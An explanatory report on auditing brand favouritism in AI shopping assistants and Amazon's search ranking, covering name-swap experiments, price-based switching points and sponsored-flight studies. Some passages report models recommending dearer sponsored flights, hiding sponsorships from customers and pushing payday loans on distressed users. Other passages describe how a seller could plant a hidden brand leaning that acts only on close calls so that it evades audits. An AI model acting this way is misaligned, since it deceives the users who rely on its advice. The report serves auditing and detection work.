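The researchers began by asking three AI search engines 80 Italian shopping questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, with and without a description of the buyer. They collected 19,200 answers. The engines mentioned and cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, with popularity measured by Google searches in Italy. Web search made almost no difference to this. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 when the engines relied on memory, and in 0.89 more when they could search.

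This pattern alone doesn't show that a famous name helps, since brands may be popular because their products are good. Monaco and colleagues ran an experiment to test this with 24 of the questions. For each, they took five product pages from brands' official sites and had four models rank them without web search. They altered only one page, which the models had ranked near the middle in a trial run. They replaced its brand, product and technology names and its web address, and left every other word unchanged. For the question about running shoes, the page came from ASICS, and other versions used the names of Nike, Mizuno and an invented brand called Kervino. The researchers also rewrote the text in three styles while keeping all the facts.

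Over 38,400 rankings, the altered page had an average rank of 3.21 under its true name and 3.65 under an invented one, where 1 is the top. The invented name lowered it by 0.44 positions (95% interval 0.23 to 0.69). Showing the page last instead of first lowered it by 0.27 positions, and rewriting the text raised it by 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

All four models ranked the page lower under the invented name, by an average of between 0.24 positions (DeepSeek) and 0.57 (GPT). The difference was larger for some brands. With the original text, the pages for Montblanc perfume, Allianz Direct car insurance and Veratour holidays each ranked more than 1.3 positions higher under the true name.

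About a third of the 0.44 came from the product's name and the rest from the brand's name. A planted leaning could be attached to either, so an auditor should swap both.

A page can also reveal its brand without naming it. When asked to guess who made the unnamed product, the models were right 38% of the time. This probably didn't distort the main result much, because the true name helped about as much on pages the models rarely recognised as on pages they often recognised.

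### One real brand among nine invented ones

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) found a much more extreme effect when the products differed only in brand name. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. The same thing happened with Anker charging cables and Duracell batteries.

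The preference mostly disappeared when an invented brand had better specifications than the real one. The models then chose the real brand only 1.7% to 4.6% of the time, depending on the type of product.

Chu and Hou then improved the invented brand's product step by step. When the two products were identical, the invented brand won 4% to 6% of the comparisons. With the smallest improvements they tested, which work out to a tenth of a star, a 10% discount or twice as many reviews, it won 64% to 80%. They estimate that it would win half the time with an extra 0.075 stars, a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews. They tested nothing between zero and the first step, so these estimates assume a straight line between the two measurements.

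The figures are also averages across models that behaved very differently. With an extra tenth of a star, the invented brand won 92% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini but only 22% of those judged by Claude. Even with the largest rating advantage, it won fewer than half of the comparisons judged by Claude.

In another of their experiments, the brand explained 1.2% of the variation in rankings, while price, rating and reviews explained 82.4%. The brand's share was small partly because the researchers varied the products so much. A medium-quality product ranked 1.50 on average under a real brand name and 5.62 under an invented one. Competing vacuum cleaners at the same price are often about equally good, so in a real market the brand may explain more than 1.2% of the variation in rankings.

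The two studies are consistent if a brand name matters mostly when the options are otherwise close. Chu and Hou's models had only the name to go on, while the pages that Monaco and colleagues used also differed in substance, which gave the models other grounds for ranking them.

### A name as evidence of quality

Suppose two charging cables have identical listings, but one is from Anker and the other from VoltBraid, a brand that Chu and Hou invented. A sensible shopper would choose Anker because it will probably still exist when the cable fails, it is more likely to accept a return, and its good reviews are less likely to be fake. The brand name gives the shopper information that the listings leave out.

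Monaco and colleagues concede that established brands often come with trust and quality control, and Chu and Hou note that their brand effect includes everything a model has learned about the brand. When products are otherwise equal, even a slight reason to prefer one is enough to decide the choice every time, so an honest adviser could also have recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

Bertrand and Mullainathan faced a similar ambiguity, because employers might have been prejudiced or might have taken a name as a sign of lower productivity. US law forbids employers to treat applicants differently by race for either reason. No such rule applies to brands, and good advice normally takes a manufacturer's reputation into account. "Equal rank at equal content" is therefore a much more questionable standard for vacuum cleaners than for job applicants.

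### Comparing two established brands

One way to reduce the problem is to compare real brands with each other instead of using invented names. When Monaco and colleagues put other real brands' names on the altered page, the better-known brand ranked only 0.05 positions above the less-known one, which could easily be chance. But even the less-known brand ranked 0.19 positions above the invented one. The models seem to have penalised unfamiliar names more than they rewarded well-known ones.

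Chu and Hou argue that their result isn't simply a penalty on unknown names, because a small improvement was enough to overcome it and because Anker was harder to beat than Duracell. This rules out a blanket refusal to recommend unknown brands, but a small improvement could also overcome a mild distrust of them. Their 670 trials are therefore weak evidence that the models favor CeraVe in particular.

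Models can treat established brands differently even when the average difference between famous and less famous brands is small. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels in 3,600 tasks, with randomly varied prices and slightly varied review scores. Five models nearly always took the first hotel listed. Eleven of the other 23 preferred all five large chains to comparable independent hotels, and the strongest preference was GPT-5.4's for Wyndham.

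These were real hotels, however, and their locations explained part of the preference. When Kireyev accounted for neighbourhood, the number of models that preferred all five chains fell from 11 to 7, and GPT-5.4's preference for Wyndham fell from 2.17 to 1.23 on a log-odds scale. At 1.23, the chain's name still multiplied the odds of a booking by about 3.4. A name swap would have held the location fixed.

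The objection partly applies even when the swap is between two established brands. One manufacturer may really have better service than the other, and the model may have learned this from thousands of owners' comments.

### Adding verified information

An auditor can also add the missing information to both listings. If a model prefers a brand because that brand's vacuum cleaners tend to last, the preference should shrink when the listings state breakdown rates, return rates and warranty terms.

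In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, for example, better résumés brought nearly 30% more callbacks for applicants with White-sounding names and a smaller gain for those with African-American-sounding names, so the gap widened. This suggests that employers weren't using names only to fill in missing information, since one might expect stronger credentials to reassure employers who doubted an applicant's unseen skills.

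Neither brand study added breakdown or return rates, but models do seem to respond to new claims in a listing. When Chu and Hou added an endorsement by dermatologists and a made-up clinical trial to the invented brand's description, the brand won 73% of comparisons, up from about 4%. Monaco and colleagues' rewriting had almost no effect, probably because it added no facts. The models often accepted the fabricated trial, so the auditor has to make sure the information is true.

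If the preference remains after the auditor adds the data, it is not due to anything the data cover. The preference could still reflect something else, such as how long the manufacturer keeps selling spare parts.

### Putting a price on the name

The auditor can also measure how much the name influences the model's choices. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, describe a way to measure this kind of influence in money. They show a model two matched products, add a marketing claim to one, and raise that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. The extra price at that point, called the switching point, plays the same role as the eight years of experience in the résumé study.

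The test used marketing claims rather than brand names, but the method works for either. For GPT-4o, the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" had a switching point of about 13%, or $17 on a $130 pair of headphones.

Varying the price helps show how strong a preference is, because the choice rate at equal prices soon reaches its maximum. GPT-4o chose the product with the claim at least 95% of the time in six of the tests, yet the switching points in those tests ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Chu and Hou's 100% figure likewise doesn't show how strong the preference for the real brand was.

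In a simple version of the model that Buecheler and colleagues use, the probability of choosing the favoured product is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − bg))

Here g is how much more the favoured product costs, in per cent, a is the pull of the name, and b is the model's sensitivity to price. The probability is one half when a = bg, so the switching point is

g* = a / b

Suppose an auditor compares two established vacuum cleaner brands with matching listings at $200. In the original model, the first brand's name has a pull of 1.2, and b is 0.3, about what Buecheler and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o in the best-seller test. The original model chooses the first brand 77% of the time at equal prices, and its switching point is 1.2 / 0.3 = 4%, or $8.

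Now suppose someone plants a leaning that raises the brand's share of ordinary recommendations from 20% to 25%. On the scale of a, this adds

ln(0.25 / 0.75) − ln(0.20 / 0.80) = 0.29

If the leaning has the same effect in a two-way comparison, *a* rises to 1.49 and the switching point rises to about 5%, or $10 on a $200 vacuum cleaner. The planted leaning is worth about $2 per machine, because the manufacturer would have to cut the price by about that much to win the same share. A stronger leaning that raised the share from 20% to 50% would add about $9.

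An auditor who estimated the two switching points separately could easily miss a difference of $2, which is 1% of the price. Buecheler and colleagues treat anything below 3% as too small for their method to measure reliably. It is better to find the price at which the original model chooses each brand half the time, then give the suspect model the same choice at that price. The suspect would choose the favoured brand 57% of the time, and about 760 answers from each model would be enough to detect the difference. At equal prices, the original might already choose the favoured brand 99% of the time. The leaning would then raise this only to 99.25%, and the auditor would need about 22,000 answers from each model.

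The auditor can also compare the switching point with the real value of a reputation. Suppose repair records show that the first brand's machines are 8 percentage points less likely to need a $100 repair. That alone justifies paying $8 more, which matches the original model's preference. The records don't justify the suspect model's extra $2, but slightly better customer service could. A switching point of $100 would be much harder to defend. The auditor can rule out quality altogether only with a choice in which the favoured product is plainly worse.

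### How far to trust the price

The switching point depends on the model's price sensitivity, b, as well as the brand name. In a test without marketing claims, Buecheler and colleagues estimated b at about 1.1 for GPT-4o. At that sensitivity, the same planted leaning would be worth only about 50 cents.

Sensitivity also differs between models. An endorsement by audio experts was worth 19.8% to GPT-4o but only 1.6% to Claude Sonnet, largely because price affected Claude's choices so strongly. Amazon's Nova Micro, by contrast, kept choosing some favoured products at more than double the price, so it had no measurable switching point for them. The method works only if price affects a model's choices. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that it did for three shopping models, which also preferred higher ratings and more reviews.

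The order of the options matters too. If the auditor alternates the positions of two products, a model that always picks the first option will choose each product half the time, regardless of price. One small Llama model picked the first option about 97% of the time. An even split is therefore meaningful only if the auditor has checked that the model responds to the products themselves.

In Kireyev's hotel data, the Wyndham name was worth roughly 19% of the room price to GPT-5.4, or $48 on a $250 room, after accounting for the neighbourhood. This estimate, based on the model's price sensitivity, combines two numbers from different versions of the analysis, and such values change with the wording of the request. When Kireyev told one model that it was booking for a value-conscious client, the amount it would pay for one more point of review score rose from $70 to $215. Buecheler and colleagues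 advise reading their own figures as rough ranges, since rewording the task moved some of them by up to 8 percentage points.

### Whether anyone planted the effect

A well-run name swap shows that the name caused the model's choice, but not that the model should have ignored the name or that someone trained it to favour that name. Monaco and colleagues found the same kind of effect in all four models and all four sectors, and it is far-fetched to suppose someone planted it for so many brands. During ordinary training, models pick up leanings like those Parikh measured.

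An auditor who has the original model can run the same brand-name swaps on it and on the suspect model. If the name is worth $8 in the original's choices and $10 in the suspect's, the listing can't explain the difference, because both models were given the same one. The difference could still be unintended, for example if the suspect's training data included newer reviews.

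## Amazon's own brands in Amazon's search results

Outsiders can't relabel the products on Amazon's website, so they can't run a name-swap test there. To check whether Amazon's search engine favours its house brands, such as Amazon Basics and Solimo, researchers have to compare products that differ in more than name. Amazon runs the search engine and owns the brands, so it would clearly benefit from any favouritism, and anyone can record where its products appear. But outsiders see only part of what makes a product worth buying, so they struggle to show that a high position is unwarranted.

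### A gap of 24 places

For *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, Waldfogel (2024) ran 100 common searches, including "AA batteries" and "vacuum cleaner", on 22 of Amazon's national websites. Weekly searches from late June 2023 to March 2024 produced over 8 million listings, about 150 per search. Amazon's own brands made up only 1.5% of the listings, but their median position was 31, compared with 76 for other products.

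Amazon's products might rank higher because they are cheaper or have better reviews. To allow for this, Waldfogel estimated

r_jcst = X_jt β + α A_j + μ_cst + ε_jcst

Here r is the position of product j in country c, for search term s in week t, with 1 at the top. X contains the product's price, number of ratings, average star rating, whether it qualifies for Amazon's Prime delivery and whether the listing is sponsored. β measures how many places a product's position changes with each of these features. A is 1 for an Amazon brand and 0 for any other. μ takes a separate value for each search, so the equation compares a battery only with other results of the same search. ε is the variation in position that the other terms don't account for.

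The estimated α was −24.3, which means that Amazon's products ranked about 24 places higher than other products with the same measured features. An extra star corresponded to a rise of about 5 places, and sponsorship to a rise of about 3. Being an Amazon brand therefore corresponded to the same rise as about four and a half extra stars on a five-star scale.

If X contained everything that should affect a product's position, α would measure favouritism. Waldfogel doubts that X is complete, and so calls α a "rank differential" rather than a measure of bias. For example, two packs of batteries can have the same price and star rating, but buyers may return one twice as often. Amazon knows the return rates and may rightly rank that pack lower, but the equation would treat the packs as equal.

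### How much the measured features matter

An earlier study, *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023), had richer data on each product. The researchers recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the US and recorded their searches with a browser extension, collecting 228,281 results from 3,019 searches by 184 people. Within a search, Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 places higher than other products on average.

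The researchers then accounted for price, reviews, delivery speed, stock and how closely the product's title matched the search. The gap shrank to 3.8 places, so these features explained almost two-fifths of the original gap. In the same analysis, sponsored products ranked 6.6 places higher. Across several versions of the analysis, the effect of being an Amazon brand was 30% to 60% as large as the effect of sponsorship.

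Farronato and colleagues also tested whether the search engine ranks familiar brands higher because shoppers prefer them. Products from 86 well-known brands, such as Duracell and Pampers, ranked only 0.7 places higher than comparable products, a difference that could easily be chance. But they could not see how often people clicked on or bought each product, and they acknowledge that these rates might justify the remaining 3.8 places.

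The difference between 3.8 places and 24 is a reason not to treat either figure as the size of Amazon's favouritism. Waldfogel used standard search terms and long lists of results, while the shoppers typed whatever they wanted and saw 76 results per search on average. Waldfogel also had no measure of relevance or stock, and used only Prime eligibility as a proxy for delivery speed. The two studies don't show how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

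### Other brands and a sudden drop

Waldfogel reduces the doubt about unmeasured quality in two ways. First, he calculates the same differential for 142 other brands that appeared at least 5,000 times. Amazon's differential was the largest of all before September 2023 and at the 98th percentile afterwards.

Kleenex, Sony and Duracell also ranked much higher than their measured features would predict. Amazon has no obvious reason to favour them, so their differentials probably reflect something shoppers like that the equation leaves out. The comparison shows that Amazon's position is unusual, but unusual appeal to shoppers would produce the same result.

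The second approach is to look at changes over time. On 6 September 2023, the EU named Amazon a gatekeeper, its legal term for a very large platform that businesses depend on to reach customers. Gatekeepers had until March 2024 to comply with new rules, including one against favouring their own products. Amazon's differential had been about 30 places since July. During October it fell abruptly to about 20 and stayed there. The differentials of the eight other brands that appeared most often, including Samsung, Philips and Logitech, barely changed.

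Suppose the differential is the sum of two parts, a favour F and the places a product earns through unmeasured quality. Write the second part as w × q, where q is how much better Amazon's products are in these respects and w is how many places the search engine awards for it. Then

before: F₁ + w × q = 30

after: F₂ + w × q = 20

Subtracting one line from the other gives F₁ − F₂ = 10. The unmeasured quality cancels out, so an outsider can estimate the change in the favour without knowing how good the products are. The size of the favour at either date remains unknown, since it could have fallen from 30 places to 20 or from 10 to zero.

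The cancellation requires both q and w to stay the same. Waldfogel argues that q does because the appeal of a brand's products changes slowly. Thousands of batteries, towels and cables are unlikely to have become less attractive on 22 websites in the same few weeks.

The assumption about w is less secure. Amazon might have changed its search engine for everyone, for example by giving less weight to past sales. If its own brands had unusually strong sales, they would have dropped in the results even though nobody had singled them out. The stability of the other brands counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because those brands may have had less of whatever factor lost weight.

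### What else could explain the drop

The timing suggests that Amazon was responding to the EU, but the differential fell by about the same amount inside and outside the EU. For a given product, the drop was smaller inside the EU, at about 0.7 places compared with 2.7 elsewhere. Amazon may have changed its search engine worldwide for convenience. It was also under pressure in the US, where the Federal Trade Commission sued it in September 2023, alleging among other things that it ranked its own products above ones it knew to be better.

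Amazon was also cutting its house brands, and the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2023 that it had eliminated dozens of them. If those products had ranked especially high, their disappearance alone would have reduced the average differential. Waldfogel checked this in a revised version of the study, *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (2024), by counting for each week only products that appeared in searches both before and after that week. The share of these Amazon products that appeared in a given week's results fell from nearly 55% to about 45%, while the share for other companies' products stayed at about 57%. Withdrawn products therefore can't account for the whole change.

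The revised version also shows that only about a quarter of the drop came from products moving down the list. The rest came from Amazon's choice of which products to show. The losses were concentrated near the top, with the number of Amazon products in roughly the first 30 positions falling by about half. Removing products at random would have left the average position of Amazon's brands unchanged. An auditor who had followed only the products that stayed on the list would have missed most of the drop.

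Amazon denies favouring its own products. In a March 2024 compliance report, it wrote that its ranking works "in an unbiased manner, using objective inputs and weighing them neutrally", and that its ranking models don't take into account whether a product is Amazon's own. Waldfogel points out that if this was true in March 2024, and the ranking had been more favourable to Amazon's products before September 2023, then Amazon must have been favouring them earlier.

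That conclusion depends on the products' appeal having stayed the same. Taken at face value, Amazon's statement also implies that the remaining 20 places are fully deserved. Alternatively, all 30 places may have been deserved, and Amazon, worried about regulators, may now rank its products too low. Waldfogel accepts that this is possible, and in that case the change made shoppers worse off. In 2025 conference slides titled *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, Waldfogel (2025) writes that "perhaps" regulatory pressure caused the change, then adds "perhaps something else".

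### Whether shoppers lose by it

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, tested what Amazon's brands are worth to shoppers. They recruited American adults who shopped on Amazon at least two or three times a month and installed a browser extension on their computers. The extension hid Amazon's brands from one randomly chosen group and hid an equal number of products, picked at random, from another. A third group saw the site as usual. Participants chose products in categories such as batteries, socks and paper towels. They had a chance of receiving one of their choices, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

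People who couldn't see Amazon's brands easily found substitutes with similar prices, star ratings and delivery terms, though with far fewer reviews. They didn't search longer or visit other shops more often than people who saw the normal site, and those who received a product were about as satisfied with it.

To estimate how much shoppers would lose without Amazon's brands, the researchers built a statistical model of what shoppers want. They used it to calculate consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay for a product and its actual price. Hiding some products in the experiment moved others up the page without changing them, so the researchers could separate the effect of a high position from the appeal, including unmeasured quality, of the products that Amazon puts there.

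In the model, removing Amazon's brands would cut consumer surplus by 5.5% (5.4% in another version of the paper), or about 18 cents per search. Removing the same number of randomly chosen products would cut it by 3.2%, which suggests that much of the loss comes from having fewer products to choose from.

In these data, Amazon's brands ranked about four places higher than products with the same visible features. The gap fell to about two places when the researchers used the model to adjust for hidden appeal, inferred from people's choices, so this appeal explained roughly half of the apparent favouritism. The researchers also used the model to simulate a rule against favouritism, and found that moving Amazon's brands down by either amount slightly reduced consumer surplus.

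Ranking Amazon's products two places higher than their average appeal warrants can help buyers, because buyers' tastes differ. Suppose most shoppers are indifferent between Amazon's batteries and a rival's, but a minority strongly prefer Amazon's. Ranking the batteries by average appeal makes the minority search for longer and barely helps the majority. Similarly, an AI assistant might still serve its users well if it recommends a vacuum cleaner brand slightly more often than the average buyer's preferences justify.

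The result doesn't show that favouritism is harmless in general. The 5.5% loss comes from a model that relies largely on outside estimates of shoppers' price sensitivity, and the figure covers only the short run. If rivals who lose sales to Amazon's brands stop developing new products, shoppers could lose more later than they gain now. The participants were also frequent Amazon customers, who may like its brands more than other people do. Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after the research was complete, according to the paper.

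### The EU rule and its enforcement

The EU restricted self-preferencing without agreement among economists on whether it hurts shoppers. Article 6(5) of its Digital Markets Act forbids a gatekeeper to rank its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and has applied to Amazon since March 2024. Deciding which products are "similar" raises the same difficulty as Waldfogel's equation, because two products can match in every feature that a regulator can see and differ in others.

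The European Commission, which enforces the act, has used the rule against Google. Its July 2026 decision, *Case DMA.100193*, found that Google Search favors Google's own services, including those for comparing shops and booking flights. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports a fine of €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company. The finding doesn't cover AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows with its search results.

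Amazon has faced questions but no such decision. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists a Commission investigation into self-preferencing in Amazon's shop from March 2024. In May 2026, *Amazon's pricing practices facing EU scrutiny over gatekeeper-law compliance* (Crofts, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked Amazon for information about how it manages prices but had not opened a formal non-compliance investigation. The 2024 investigation therefore seems to have been a preliminary inquiry, and no formal case over Amazon's own brands seems to have followed.

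Amazon argues that the rule should not extend to the design of its shop. It says that promoting its own brands is like choosing what to put in a shop window, as every retailer does. Supermarkets do promote their own brands, and shoppers generally expect it. The comparison is weaker for search results that Amazon describes as neutral, and weaker still for an AI assistant that people ask for advice.

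### Comparing versions of an AI model around a deal

An auditor could look for a sudden change in an AI assistant in the same way. Suppose the assistant's company signs a deal with a vacuum cleaner manufacturer in March and releases a new version of its model in May. The auditor asks both versions the same shopping questions and finds that the manufacturer's share of recommendations has risen from 20% to 25%. The auditor doesn't need to know what share the brand deserves, as long as that share hasn't changed.

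This assumption is riskier for an AI model than for Amazon's shop. Amazon's products changed slowly while Waldfogel tracked the ranking each week, but a new model version can change many things at once, including its information about vacuum cleaners and how it weighs price against reliability. Parikh found that one ordinary stage of training can shift the balance between two brands by 11 to 24 percentage points.

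The auditor can allow for some of this by checking whether other companies' models changed over the same period. If the manufacturer launched a much better machine in April, models trained on the reviews should recommend it more often too. The estimate is then

change due to the new version = (25% − 20%) − (peers' share after − peers' share before)

If the peers moved from 20% to 21%, the unexplained rise is 4 points. Lasting differences between the models cancel out, whereas they would bias a comparison of the models' shares at a single date. The estimate is less precise than such a comparison because it combines the sampling errors of four batches of answers (from the suspect and from a peer model, before and after) instead of two. To detect a rise of this size with the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the auditor needs about 3,300 independent answers in each batch. At half a cent per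 answer, the four batches cost about $66. This calculation covers only sampling error. A single peer might also have changed for unrelated reasons, so using several is safer.

The auditor should also look at the other brands in the suspect's answers. Suppose the new version moved the shares of 100 brands of similar size in different product categories, and the manufacturer's share rose the most. If the deal had no effect, the chance of this would be about 1%. But if 30 of the brands rose by five points or more, the manufacturer's rise would be unremarkable. This check works only if the auditor named the brand and the event beforehand, because some brand always rises the most, and a journalist could probably find a deal to go with it.

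A real deal can also improve a brand's standing for legitimate reasons. The manufacturer may give the assistant an up-to-date catalogue with prices, stock levels and repair information that rivals haven't supplied. The assistant would then have better reason to recommend its machines, though the user might still want to know about the deal. The auditor can test whether the extra information explains the brand's advantage by giving the model equally complete information about every brand. If the brand's share rises when a contract begins and falls when it ends, gradual improvement in the product is a poor explanation for both changes.

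Waldfogel could study the drop only because the data collection started about ten weeks before the EU named Amazon a gatekeeper. An auditor of AI models also has to start saving answers before a model changes, since a company may withdraw the old version when it releases the new one. Several earlier versions are better than one, because they show how much the brand's share normally moves between releases. The auditor should record every brand the assistant mentions as well as its first choice, because most of the change may be in which products appear at all, as it was in Amazon's search results.

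These answers can show that something changed, but only the company has the records needed to tell whether the change was warranted. For Amazon, Waldfogel says an auditor needs each product's position, features, owner and sales, and some way to measure how much a higher position raises sales. The auditor can then compare products shown in the same position. If Amazon lifts its own batteries to fifth place when they deserve tenth, they should sell less well there than a rival's batteries that earned fifth place. For an AI assistant, the equivalent records are its recommendations, the product information it used, and what users bought and returned. The company would also need to randomize the order of some recommendations, to separate the effect of being named first from the appeal of the product.

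To find out whether someone planted the leaning, the auditor needs different records, including dated copies of the model and its system prompt, the training examples added between versions, and the instructions given to the people or software that judged the answers. The auditor also needs the contract with the manufacturer and the staff's messages about the change. If an employee added 5,000 examples praising the manufacturer's machines the week after the deal, the records could show who asked for them and why. If nobody added such examples, the new catalogue might have caused the same rise.

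## The dearer sponsored flight: when quality cannot explain the choice

A dominated option is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none. Suppose two shops sell the same vacuum cleaner with the same warranty and delivery, one for $200 and the other for $250. Quality can't justify choosing the $250 offer, so a model that keeps recommending it is favouring that shop without good reason. The auditor doesn't need a reference model to detect this, because the model should never recommend the more expensive offer.

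### Two flights to Mumbai

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models from seven families a similar choice. They told each model that it was an assistant on a flight-booking website and named three sponsoring airlines. A customer then asked for a same-day flight from New York to Mumbai. The model had to suggest either a sponsor's flight at $1,200 to $1,500 or another airline's at $500 to $699.

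The researchers encouraged the models to favour the sponsors but did not order them to. One version of the instruction read "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines", and two other wordings gave similar results. The researchers also described the customer, who might be a neurosurgeon or a fast-food worker. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

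Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer named the cheaper airline and asked to book with it. The researchers checked whether the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway and whether it mentioned the sponsorship. The last column of the table averages their figures across settings.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship after bringing up the flight |
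|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Four of these models came out in November 2025 and Qwen 3 Next two months earlier. Their makers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

Across all the models in the second experiment, 65% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. Nobody had told the models whether to disclose it. They left out the price much less often (21%, mostly in older or weaker models). The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so a customer who checked the facts in these answers would have found nothing wrong.

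### Was the sponsored flight really worse?

The two flights differed in more than price. Nearly all the flights were economy with one stop, but the airlines differed and the arrival times varied by up to about two hours. A neurosurgeon might reasonably pay more to fly with a better airline.

Wu and colleagues drew the sponsors at random for each trial, so the sponsored airline was the better one about as often as the worse one. A model that chose on quality alone would therefore have picked it about half the time. Grok's 83% is too high for quality to explain. Claude's 28% is harder to interpret, because the paper reports no trials without sponsors to show how often Claude would have chosen the more expensive flight anyway.

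In one variation, which comes closer to true dominance, the customer had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, so no advantage of the more expensive flight could justify recommending it. The models still recommended it in 21.4% of trials on average, and the older Claude 3 Haiku did so in 82.3%.

An auditor looking for a planted leaning can't pick the favoured brand at random, because whoever planted the leaning has already chosen it. The auditor therefore has to make the favoured product worse in every quality its brand name might signal. Its listing should show a higher price, a shorter warranty and a higher breakdown rate than the rival's, and the price gap should be far larger than anything the name could plausibly be worth.

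When one product is clearly worse, a few trials are enough to reveal a bias. Suppose an honest model picks the worse product by mistake in 2% of trials. The chance that it does so in five or more of ten trials is less than one in a million. As in a name-swap test, the auditor should alternate the order of the products.

### Leanings that act only on close calls

A model that fails this test has an unwarranted preference. A model may pass and still have one, because a small leaning can decide many choices between similar options yet have almost no effect when one option is clearly better.

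Take the two vacuum cleaner brands from the name-swap example, where the probability of choosing the favoured brand was 1 / (1 + e^−(a − bg)). The name's pull, a, was 1.2 in the original model and 1.49 after someone planted a leaning, and the price sensitivity, b, was 0.3. If the favoured machine costs 25% more than an otherwise identical rival, then bg is 7.5 and the probabilities are

original: 1 / (1 + e^6.30) = 0.18%

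suspect: 1 / (1 + e^6.01) = 0.24%

Both models pass the test. The auditor would need about 89,000 answers from each to tell them apart with this choice, compared with about 760 at the price where the original model chooses each brand half the time. A careful seller could make the leaning even harder to catch by training the model to favour the brand only when the products are within a few per cent of each other in price and quality. The model would then pass every dominated-option test, and the seller would lose little, because competing products are often that similar.

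Many real choices also have no dominated option. In one of Kireyev's hotel tasks, a three-star hotel with a review score of 8.0 costs $148 a night, and a four-star hotel with a score of 8.2 costs $281. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the three-star hotel, while some smaller models chose the four-star one, and either choice is defensible. Kireyev concludes that we can't tell from a model's choices whether its remaining tendency to favour a hotel chain is a preference or an association it absorbed in training.

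### Asking for a table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both of which were in the original study, and added ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models recommended it in 53%.

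The researchers then added one of four short requests to the customer's message.

| Added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

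The table may have added little, although the paper's title attributes the effect to it. The most effective request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone had nearly the same effect on the open models.

The measurements depend on which language model classifies the answers. On the same answers from the open models, GPT-4o put the sponsored share at 47% and the smaller GPT-4o mini put it at 71%. The result for the table request stayed between 1.0% and 1.9% with all three judges the researchers tried. In the second experiment, their first attempt found that only 3% of answers hid the sponsorship, because the judge treated the models' private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, as visible to the customer. An auditor who uses a language model to classify answers should therefore also read a sample of the answers.

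Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. When a user described money troubles and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short, very expensive loans, the open models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. The researchers argue that a person in distress is in no position to compare offers, but they tried the table request only on flights, so it isn't known whether it would help here. Their count also includes any answer containing the phrase "payday loan", even as a warning. They checked 30 answers and put the error from this below 2%, but with so small a sample it could be as high as about 10%. In Wu and colleagues' version of this test, Claude Opus 4.5 promoted the lenders in at most 1% of trials, while the other nine models did so in at least 60%.

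None of this tests a leaning trained into a model's weights. A request for the cheapest flight would probably work against such a leaning too, because it leaves the model almost nothing to judge. It would be less useful for vacuum cleaners, since few people just want the cheapest one. In the flight experiment, the researchers supplied both options, but a shopper who asks an assistant for a comparison table lets the model choose the brands and features to compare. The leaning could affect both choices, and the table would still look neutral. An auditor could check for this by counting how often each brand appears in the table as well as how often it wins.

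### Whether shoppers notice

The eBook experiments by Salvi and colleagues show the effect of sponsored persuasion when no option is dominated. The table compares the search page with the four chatbot versions, which ran on models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| What the participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Share of titles named as promoted that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
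| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column counts people who noticed no bias as zero.

With a fifth of the books sponsored, picking at random would give 20%. The chat format made little difference, and nearly all of the increase came from the instruction to persuade. Labels didn't help much, since the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance.

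The books differed in so many ways that nobody could call a particular recommendation wrong. The researchers could still rule out quality as the explanation because they had chosen the sponsored titles at random. This kind of test requires control over which products the system promotes, so a company could run it on its own assistant but an outside auditor could not.

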